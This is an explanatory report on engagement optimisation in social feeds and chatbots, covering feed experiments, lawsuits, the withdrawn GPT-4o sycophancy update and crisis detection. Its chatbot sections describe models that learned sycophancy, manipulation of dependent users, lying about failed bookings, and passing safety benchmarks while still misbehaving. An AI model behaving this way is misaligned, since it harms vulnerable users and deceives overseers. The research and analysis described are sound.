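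Most large platforms give weight to quality. That alone doesn't prove that quality increases retention enough to justify the weight, because the platforms may also be trying to satisfy advertisers, regulators and app stores.

### Switching the algorithm off

A simple way to test whether engagement ranking does harm is to switch it off. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment, run with Meta's cooperation, that gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election.

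Switching participants from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one cut their time on the platforms by about a fifth. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, participants who kept the algorithm spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the chronological group spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so some of the lost time went to other feeds.

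On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced uncivil content by 43% but increased content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%, so it was not clearly healthier. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge or in affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other party's supporters. In a parallel experiment, removing reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds reduced content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6% and time spent by about 5%, but again did not significantly change polarisation.

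These results suggest that a feed without an engagement objective is not necessarily safer. They are weaker evidence that engagement ranking is harmless, because Facebook's algorithm was not optimising engagement alone. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it also included quality measures, which a chronological feed loses along with the predictions of clicks and comments. Facebook also introduced its emergency boost for trustworthy news in the middle of the experiment, so participants with the ordinary algorithm may have had a version with stronger safeguards than usual.

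The experiment was also limited because the participants' friends still used the ordinary feed, so the algorithm continued to shape the network in which people wrote and shared posts. Michael Wagner, a professor who monitored the collaboration between Meta and the academics, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

A later experiment suggests another reason why switching an algorithm off can appear to have no effect. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues worked without X's help. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Among users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, engagement rose by 0.14 SD and political opinions became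 more conservative. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably than users who stayed on the chronological feed. Users who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change in opinion.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off had a significant effect on affective polarisation. A study that only switches the algorithm off will miss any effects that outlast it. Someone who found extreme dieting accounts through an algorithm and now follows thirty of them could also still be affected after it is switched off.

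### Re-ranking live feeds

Switching users to a chronological feed replaces the platform's ranking algorithm entirely. Re-ranking experiments keep the algorithm and move only certain kinds of posts, so they are a better test of whether a company could make its feed safer without losing users.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) re-ranked the feeds of X users during the 2024 US election campaign. Their browser extension sent each feed to a language model to check posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. For some of the 1,256 participants, the extension moved posts expressing at least four of these attitudes far down the feed. For others, it added more such posts. The experiment lasted ten days, and the extension re-ranked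 feeds for the last seven.

People who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, while those who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer of the posts also reported less anger, by about 5 points out of 100, and less sadness, by about 4. Both emotions rose by similar amounts among people who saw more. The effects on mood had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

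Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement and concluded that any effect would be small, but their results are also consistent with a loss that a platform would care about. With fewer hostile posts, people visited X 1.49 times a day, compared with 1.53 in the control group (about 3% less), and liked 4.15% of posts instead of 4.96% (about 16% less). These differences could easily be due to chance in a study of this size, but they could also be real, and platforms pay attention to changes of half a percent. The researchers had also told participants to use X every day, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people would return by choice.

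In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test of five ranking methods on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time. It had 9,386 participants and ran from September 2024 to February 2025. One method promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another also demoted insults and outrage. The other three added or substituted posts, such as news from reliable sources or political posts likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans.

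On average, the five methods reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD, a very small effect. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit but rose by 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms can still benefit society without losing engagement. If X's ranking had already maximised time spent, a change made for another purpose should not have increased it.

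This is the best experimental evidence that engagement and another goal can improve together on a live feed. However, participants with the altered feeds reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 SD. If people on X spent longer there but enjoyed it less, the extra 19 seconds may not have benefited them. Like the viewer of confusing tutorials, they may have needed more time to find what they came for. The survey results combine all three platforms, so they don't show whether people on X enjoyed it less.

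Two of the five methods, adding news and showing people posts that contradicted political stereotypes, accounted for most of the decline in reported experience. Promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones reduced polarisation by 0.042 SD, more than the average, without a significant decline in experience. This method was the most promising, though it still appeared to reduce time on Facebook.

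The experiment covered only desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. About 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 3,739 responded to the last survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign that the response rate differed between the groups. They think the effects would be larger if a platform changed its algorithm for everyone, because people who post would adapt to what the feed rewards. No experiment on scattered individuals can test that or show whether total use would rise or fall if everyone's friends also had the new feed.

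### Self-harm and eating disorders

Political hostility is fairly easy to study, since it is common and people will answer questions about it. The evidence on users in crisis is much thinner. None of the feed experiments described here reports an effect on self-harm, eating disorders or suicide. Apart from Facebook's 2018 survey, these are the closest they came:

| Experiment | Measure | Result |
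|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues, seven days of re-ranking | Anger and sadness | Changed during use, no significant effect afterwards |
| Gauthier and colleagues, seven weeks | Subjective well-being | No significant effect |
| Stray and colleagues, six months | Well-being | No effect found |
| Instagram's internal test of hiding likes | Negative comparison with others | Down 2%, with no effect on general well-being |

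Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. This table does not show that feeds are safe for vulnerable people, because a small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. If a feed lowered the well-being of one user in fifty by 1 SD and did not affect anyone else, the average would fall by 0.02 SD, which is too small for most of these studies to detect.

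Acute crises are even harder to detect because they are rare. Suppose one user in a thousand has a crisis during a six-month experiment, and a new ranking rule raises this to 1.2 in a thousand. With 5,000 people in each group, researchers would expect five crises in the control group and six in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, they would need about 430,000 people per group. They would also have to find out who had been in crisis, which a feed doesn't record. Yet on a platform with 100 million users, the same rule would cause 20,000 additional crises in six months.

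Large platforms have enough users to run such a test, but outside researchers generally do not. Ethics also limits what researchers can test. Piccardi and colleagues were able to show some volunteers more partisan hostility for a week, but no ethics committee is likely to approve showing teenagers more posts about self-harm. Researchers could still test the effect of reducing such posts while a control group keeps its existing feed, as in ordinary A/B tests.

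Cunningham and colleagues mention a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users with the most of it, rather than the average across all users. This is a better target for safety because a company can lower the average while the most exposed users see as much as before.

Specific aims also seem to work better than general ones. One platform at the workshop said it was possible to reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but quite difficult to improve general well-being. A company that wants to know whether its feed worsens eating disorders would therefore do better to track the users most exposed to dieting content than to add a well-being question to every A/B test.

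### The Los Angeles verdict

Courts have considered the harm to individuals that these experiments could not measure. On 25 March 2026, the jury in Kaley's case found Meta and Google responsible for harm to her mental health and awarded her $6 million, half of it punitive damages. Meta's share was 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Kaley had been on Instagram since she was 11. She testified that she had withdrawn from friends and family and developed depression and a distorted view of her body. At school she would run to the bathroom to check how many likes her posts had.

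The jurors had to decide whether her compulsive use of social media was a "substantial factor" in her problems, and whether the defective design of the platforms directly caused her distress. They did not have to decide whether the companies had created her problems. Her lawyers concentrated on design because US law largely protects companies from liability for what their users post. They criticised infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters, and compared the apps to a "digital casino". The verdict therefore concerned many features together and did not isolate the effect of ranking by engagement. Nobody asked the jurors whether a different ranking rule would have prevented the harm.

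Meta and Google denied that social media causes such problems and argued that Kaley's had other causes. Her medical records described emotional and physical abuse at home, and her therapist had never recorded social media use as a factor. After the verdict, Google said it would appeal and that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. Meta said it disagreed with the verdict and was considering its legal options. TikTok and Snapchat, which Kaley had also sued, settled before the trial.

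Michigan Public's report also describes Meta's internal finding about 11-year-olds differently from NPR's earlier story. In this version, they were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to competing apps, a comparison between apps rather than age groups. Meta's rules required users to be at least 13.

The jury had to judge what would have happened to one person, Kaley, without the apps. An experiment compares groups and estimates an average effect, but it usually can't show which participants the feed harmed. The verdict and the findings of no average effect on well-being can both be right, because a feed might seriously injure a few people, help some others and make little difference to the rest.

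The lawsuits also don't show how many people have been injured. Kaley's case was a test case for about 2,000 others brought by parents and school districts. People who sue already believe that social media has harmed them or their children, so they are not a random sample of users. Even if all of them won, the number of wins would be a poor measure of how often a feed harms someone, because many injured users never go to court.

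## Chatbots trained or selected on user approval and return visits

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can produce as much flattery as users will reward and fit it to whatever they have just confided.

Users' behaviour can shape a chatbot in three ways. A company can train it on their ratings, so that answers people liked become more common. It can train it on how long people keep talking or whether they come back. Or it can leave usage out of training, build several versions and release the one that does best in an A/B test. The three methods reward different behaviour, though people tend to call them all "optimising for engagement".

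### Ratings, conversation length and the choice between versions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a live chatbot with a reward model that predicts whether a user will respond to a message with a "Love" reaction. The developers compared the existing chatbot with two new versions, one trained with a moderate weight on this prediction and one with a heavy weight, on at least a million prompts each. Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and by 28% with the heavy one. The biggest increases came in emotional uses such as role-play, relationship support and companionship.

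The heavily trained version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, plausibly because people tend to respond well to a warm goodbye. Training for longer conversations would have discouraged this habit and encouraged others, such as ending every answer with a new question. So a company can truthfully say it doesn't train for time spent and still have a chatbot that tells people what they like to hear.

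Developers have also trained chatbots directly for engagement, as Irvine and colleagues did with a companion chatbot in 2023. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites that work among documented cases of developers releasing a chatbot, collecting data from real users and retraining it. Return visits are harder to train on than ratings because nobody can trace them to a single reply, but they are easy to count in an A/B test.

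Repeatedly choosing between versions can change a chatbot a lot, even if each choice changes it only a little. Suppose a company prepares four versions for every release and picks the one with the highest return rate. Suppose also that return rate and sycophancy have a correlation of 0.3 across versions. If both follow bell curves, the winner will on average be about 1.03 standard deviations (SD) above the mean on return rate and 0.3 × 1.03, or 0.31 SD, above the mean on sycophancy. After five releases, the chatbot will be about 1.5 SD more sycophantic than at the start, provided each new batch is centred on the previous winner and varies as much as the last. These figures are invented, but they show how a company could make a chatbot more sycophantic without rewarding flattery or even measuring it.

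### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings and selection both played a part in the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. In the second and longer of two accounts published within days, the company said that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

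Changes that are harmless separately can together favour flattery over honesty, as an example with invented scores shows. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. Suppose two changes each move 0.1 of the weight from the main signal to approval. Either change alone would pass a test, because the honest answer would still win by 0.71 to 0.69. Together they raise approval's weight to 0.4, and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

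The new version then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Its scores on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in the launch process measured it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

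OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and the unease of a few testers. It relied on the numbers and released the new version, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

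Willison's blog page *7 posts tagged "sycophancy"* collects some details about the ChatGPT update. ChatGPT told one Reddit user that his plan to sell excrement on a stick was genius and encouraged him to invest $30,000 in it. The old system prompt instructed the model to match the user's "vibe", and the new one instructed it to be direct and avoid flattery. Many people blamed the old wording for the sycophancy, but OpenAI later said it was not the cause. The company also acknowledged that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

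OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the earlier and shorter account, attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. In it, the company promises to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction" instead. This is again a proposal to optimise over a longer horizon, and whether it would have helped depends on what the company would have measured.

### The version called "HH"

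According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a later New York Times investigation into OpenAI, daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Among the candidates for the April update, a version labelled "HH" internally did best in A/B tests because its users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's behaviour tried HH, found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it.

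The Times's account differs from OpenAI's in two ways. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but the Times reported that a team had named the problem. OpenAI also wrote only that users had liked the new version, while the Times specified that they had returned to it more. OpenAI did say that its A/B tests measure usage patterns, among other things, so the second difference may be one of detail.

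If the reporting is right, measuring return visits instead of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would not have prevented the release, because the same version did better on both. A longer test might have given a different result, since people might have tired of constant praise after three months, as YouTube's viewers seem to have tired of trashy videos. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so its effect on long-term retention is unknown.

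The Times also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One of them, Adam Raine, died on 11 April, before OpenAI released HH, so the update can't explain his death. The version that OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy, according to The Decoder. About 50 cases found by reporters are weak evidence of how often such crises occur among the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week, or of how many would have happened without it.

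Pressure to bring users back continued after the rollback. The Times reported that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition. Users were not connecting with the newer GPT-5 as they had with GPT-4o, and the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### What a model learns from a few exploitable users

GPT-4o became sycophantic towards nearly everyone, which is why so many people noticed. A few months earlier, Williams and colleagues had shown that training on user feedback can also produce a model that misbehaves with only a few people.

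They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already undergone safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot to make well-rated responses more likely, let it talk to more simulated users, and repeated the process. They used about 128,000 different opening situations of four kinds:

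- In therapy-style chats, users wanted encouragement for things like drug use or violence. The model learned to encourage them.
- When a flight booking failed, users disliked hearing about the error, which they could not see for themselves. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking.
- Some users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rated the conversation higher if they went ahead and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks.
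- On political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever opinion the user seemed to hold, however extreme.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. In the first experiments, all the simulated users in each situation gave feedback that rewarded it, which is unrealistic for therapy because many real people would value a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which as few as 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. These users' background information included hints that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. After training, the model encouraged harmful behaviour in this minority and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

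Suppose ordinary users rate sensible answers 0.8 on average and harmful ones 0.2, while exploitable users rate them 0.3 and 0.9. If 2% of users are exploitable, a model that gives everyone sensible answers averages 0.790, and one that gives everyone harmful answers averages 0.214. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives harmful answers only to exploitable users averages 0.802. Training on ratings will therefore favour the third model if training can produce it, and a company that looks only at the average will see a slight improvement.

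The retention argument depends on harmed users lowering the average by leaving, but users harmed by these chatbots raise it because they approve of what is hurting them.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to change the behaviour, even when these made up 75% of the data. The examples improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of travelling, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. This problem was harder for the filter to detect.

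Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change. When 2% of the users in training were exploitable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's. This is unsurprising because benchmark questions don't come from users who appear to depend on the chatbot.

The experiment is limited because the users were simulated, conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and the effect occurred only when harmful replies earned good ratings. Training became unstable when the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps. The main model was small even for 2024, but harmful behaviour also emerged in larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family. The result did not depend on telling the model outright that a user was gullible.

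Later evidence from real users supports part of the finding. OpenAI's account confirms that a thumbs signal can make a commercial chatbot more agreeable, at least in combination with other changes. The live test with Love reactions confirms that such training has its largest effect in emotional conversations, where dependent users are likely to be. Unlike the simulations, it also shows that a model can exploit ratings in a fairly harmless way, by saying goodbye too soon. Neither case tested whether a deployed chatbot learns to single out vulnerable people. This behaviour has been demonstrated only with simulated users, and outsiders would struggle to check for it without a company's data.

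### How people respond to flattery

The simulations assumed that some users reward answers that are bad for them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether real people do this. It first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models said the poster was not at fault 51% of the time on average.

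The researchers then ran two randomised experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a conflict and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did. The table compares the sycophantic group's average answers with the other group's.

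| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the answers' quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Thumbs ratings and return visits would both have favoured the version that left people less inclined to apologise. In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the effect on apologies.

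These effects hardly changed when Cheng and colleagues accounted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, and they conclude that anyone can be susceptible. The problem is therefore broader than the one Williams and colleagues simulated, although milder, so a company cannot solve it just by finding a few gullible users and ignoring their ratings.

Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return but did not observe whether they did. They chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing anyone, and measured the effects straight after a single conversation. The experiments therefore show that people prefer a flattering adviser and that such an adviser shifts their judgement in the short run. Testing whether people become dependent on one over months would take a trial that followed the same users for that long.

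People may also fail to notice manipulation in the replies they rate. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 participants pairs of chatbot replies in 11 scenarios. One reply in each pair contained a manipulative tactic, such as unwarranted agreement or an attempt to prolong the conversation. Participants readily spotted blatant cases, like a chatbot pretending to be an authority or prying into private matters. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or took them to be normal chatbot behaviour, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement. Most people who recognised manipulation resisted it, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred it because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining.

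With only 34 participants, the study can't establish how common each reaction is. But it identifies two kinds of user whose ratings would not reveal a problem: those who don't see the tactic and those who see it and like it. Shi and colleagues also cite research by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and less reliable, particularly with users who expressed vulnerability. Developers adjust warmth, among other qualities, between versions, so a release that people find friendlier needs a separate check on whether its advice has got worse.

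### Measurements from 2026

Anthropic's more recent *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from ordinary use of the company's chatbot, Claude, in March and April 2026. Limited to one conversation per user, the sample contained about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A second Claude model then judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, for instance by praising an idea more than it deserved or giving way when the user objected.

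It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the requests for guidance but about a third of the sycophantic conversations. In a typical example, the chatbot agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. When people pushed back, the sycophancy rate was 18%, twice the rate in conversations where they didn't. So people can get Claude to agree by insisting, even though its developer is trying to discourage sycophancy. If the developer then trained on user ratings from those conversations, it might reward the model for giving way.

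Anthropic corrected the problem using feedback that did not depend on user approval. It invented relationship scenarios based on the ways people push back, had Claude write two responses to each, and used another copy of Claude to grade them against the company's written principles. Anthropic then tested its newer models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and its answers improved in other areas too.

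That is an encouraging result for a chatbot that people already consulted about their private lives. However, many things change between two models, and Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training. The company also used its own model to grade its own product, although staff checked a small subset of the results. The test conversations came from people who chose to share them through the feedback button, and Claude's users are not representative of the population.

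The 9% rate isn't comparable with the 51% in the study by Cheng and colleagues. They selected conflicts in which other people had judged the user to be wrong, whereas Anthropic looked at all kinds of requests for guidance, many of which give a chatbot little opportunity to be sycophantic. Neither figure measures harm to users. Anthropic could see Claude's responses but not what people did afterwards, and it suggests follow-up interviews to find out.

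### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that Florida had sued in June. The new complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one repeated argument than to eight independent findings.

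The states allege that OpenAI earned users' trust by designing ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion. They say the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with parents or friends. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite the sycophancy of some models and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. Florida makes a similar claim. *Florida files first in the nation lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Keller Postman, 2026), by the state's outside lawyers, describes a design that mimics empathy so that people share more and engage more deeply.

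The states' main charge, however, concerns deception rather than engagement. They allege under their consumer protection laws that OpenAI told the public its product was safe when it was not. They also allege a public nuisance, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*. A state could win by proving that the safety claims were misleading, without proving why ChatGPT behaved as it did. Even evidence that usage had shaped the product might not prove deception. The states want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works.

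OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. It pointed to parental controls, reminders to take a break and the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it introduced in August 2026. According to company figures reported by Levy (2026) in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and teenage users spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it.

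The allegations may all concern events before the teenage version existed, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), but the states say it is far from clear that the current product is any less dangerous. Common Sense Media, which assesses media and technology for children, had said a week earlier that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

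### Checking what the companies say they optimise

The 15-minute figure supports OpenAI's statement that it does not target time spent, but an average reveals little about heavy users. If 95% of teenagers spent 8 minutes a day on ChatGPT and the other 5% spent 140 minutes, the average would still be under 15. Raine's nearly four hours would barely have changed the average. Laura Zimmerman, who directs research on young people and AI at Common Sense Media, also asked whether OpenAI knows which of its users are teenagers. The average leaves out any 15-year-old whom the company takes for an adult. OpenAI could answer much of this by publishing how it estimates age and how use is distributed, including the longest sessions and late-night use.

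Usage figures would still not show what the company was trying to increase. OpenAI watches return visits, so it could be sincere in what it says about time spent and still select versions that people come back to. Anthropic says that Claude should avoid "fostering excessive engagement", but that guidance covers the model's behaviour, and Anthropic does not say there which usage measures affect its choice between versions.

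To check such claims, an outside auditor would need the list of reward signals and their weights, along with records of release decisions, including the versions the company rejected. In its account of the April update, OpenAI names the thumbs signal but gives neither its weight nor any numbers from the A/B test. The most useful records would cover cases where one version brought people back more often and another treated them better. If the company regularly released the second, its claim would be credible. By the Times's account, OpenAI did the opposite when it released HH. It later withdrew that version, which had done well with users, but only after it had reached the public and drawn complaints. The lawsuits may reveal some of these records, since courts can order companies to hand over internal documents.

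Researchers can test a chatbot's behaviour without any of this, for example by telling it goodnight and recording whether it tries to keep the conversation going. But the model trained by Williams and colleagues behaved well with most users and harmfully with those who seemed dependent on it. A tester with a new account would probably see only the good behaviour. To see the harmful behaviour, she would have to give the chatbot the kind of background a vulnerable user might reveal over several months, or get real users' consent to examine their conversations.

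## Detecting a person in crisis

Crisis detection means estimating from a person's words or behaviour whether they are at acute risk, for example of suicide. A product that holds attention well may already have some of this ability. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated ratings learned to identify users who seemed dependent on it and gave them its worst advice. To protect people, a company has to train a system to recognise risk and also decide what happens when the system detects it.

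### Predicting risk and predicting use

An engagement model is trained on how users respond to what they are shown. The product automatically records whether someone watches or skips a video, and that record serves as the training label. A crisis detector needs an expert to judge whether a message shows danger, because the logs rarely include what happened to the person afterwards.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company writes detailed guides to the signs of distress and to good and bad responses, and has outside experts review them. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating the model's answers or advising on the approach. When clinicians judged whether the same response was desirable, they agreed 71–77% of the time. If two equally reliable raters make independent mistakes and agree 75% of the time,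 each is right about 85% of the time. A model graded against one clinician's opinion could therefore score badly on some good answers.

The two kinds of model also need different measures of success. A detector can miss someone in danger or flag someone who is fine, and the consequences are very different. Overall accuracy doesn't show how often each mistake happens. If 0.15% of users are at risk, a detector that never flags anybody is 99.85% accurate but misses everyone at risk.

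An engagement model may pick up signs of distress without expert labels. Suppose a woman opens a video app at three in the morning several nights running, searches repeatedly for ways to stop eating, and watches for two hours. If people with this pattern finish 40% of the fasting videos they see, and others finish 5%, a model that predicts viewing will learn the pattern because doing so improves its predictions. A feed ranked by predicted viewing will then show her more fasting videos. A detector could use the same history to estimate that she may have an eating disorder, and the company could show her fewer. The engagement objective doesn't favour showing her fewer, since it counts only whether she watches.

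The engagement model will also miss signs of distress that don't help predict use. Someone who withdraws from everything during a crisis, including the app, looks like a customer losing interest. The product might send her a notification to win her back.

FOSI's *The AI Personalization Safety Debate* criticises simple word filters for reacting to keywords and restricted content rather than to the distress that leads a child to look for harmful material. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) gives an example with no alarming keyword, in which a user who has not slept for two nights says he is invincible and can drive 24 hours a day. It acknowledges that ChatGPT might not recognise this as dangerous and could reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity.

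### Rare crises and false alarms

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among a million weekly users, that is 1,500 people. The table shows how three hypothetical detectors would perform on this population.

| Detector | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | People missed |
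|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% of the rest | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% | 150 |
| The same detector with a stricter threshold: catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% | 600 |
| A better detector: catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% | 150 |

Seven out of eight people the first detector flags are not at risk, even though it catches 90% of those who are and wrongly flags only 1% of those who are not. This happens because very few people are at risk. Raising the threshold removes most of the false alarms but quadruples the number of at-risk people missed. Only a better detector can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. OpenAI accepts that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the dangerous conversations, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease.

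False alarms also accumulate. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary users each week, and its mistakes are independent from week to week, about 41% of those users will be flagged at least once in a year. At 0.1% a week, the figure is 5%.

How many false alarms a company should accept depends on what it does with a flag. Let p be the probability that a flagged person is at risk, b the good done by acting when she is, and c the harm done by acting when she isn't. Acting is worthwhile if pb is greater than (1 − p)c, or equivalently if p is greater than c/(b + c). Showing a hotline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm. If b is twenty times c, the company should show it whenever p is above 5%, and even the first detector's flags exceed that threshold on average. Alerting a parent by mistake can do serious harm. If b is only three times c, p must be above 25%, and the first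 detector isn't accurate enough to justify an alert.

Human reviewers can filter out mistakes before anyone outside the company hears of them, but the work takes many people. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. With that many users, the first detector would flag 11.3 million people a week. If each case took ten minutes, OpenAI would need about 47,000 full-time reviewers, or about 9,800 with the better detector. A company with a small team can send only the most alarming cases to a person. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

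The 0.15% figure covers only people who are explicit about suicidal planning or intent, so it leaves out those who hint at suicide or don't mention it. It also depends on automated detection. Simply counting the first detector's flags would put 1.13% of users at risk, more than seven times the true rate. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures a great deal. Almost a year later, in August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the estimate to 900 million users and arrived at 1.35 million people a week. At the same rate, the figure for a billion users would be 1.5 million.

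### From flagged messages to safer answers

A company's software can flag messages without the company looking for users in danger. According to his parents' complaint, OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of Adam Raine's messages before his death in April 2025. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that while ChatGPT was drawing some users into delusions, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

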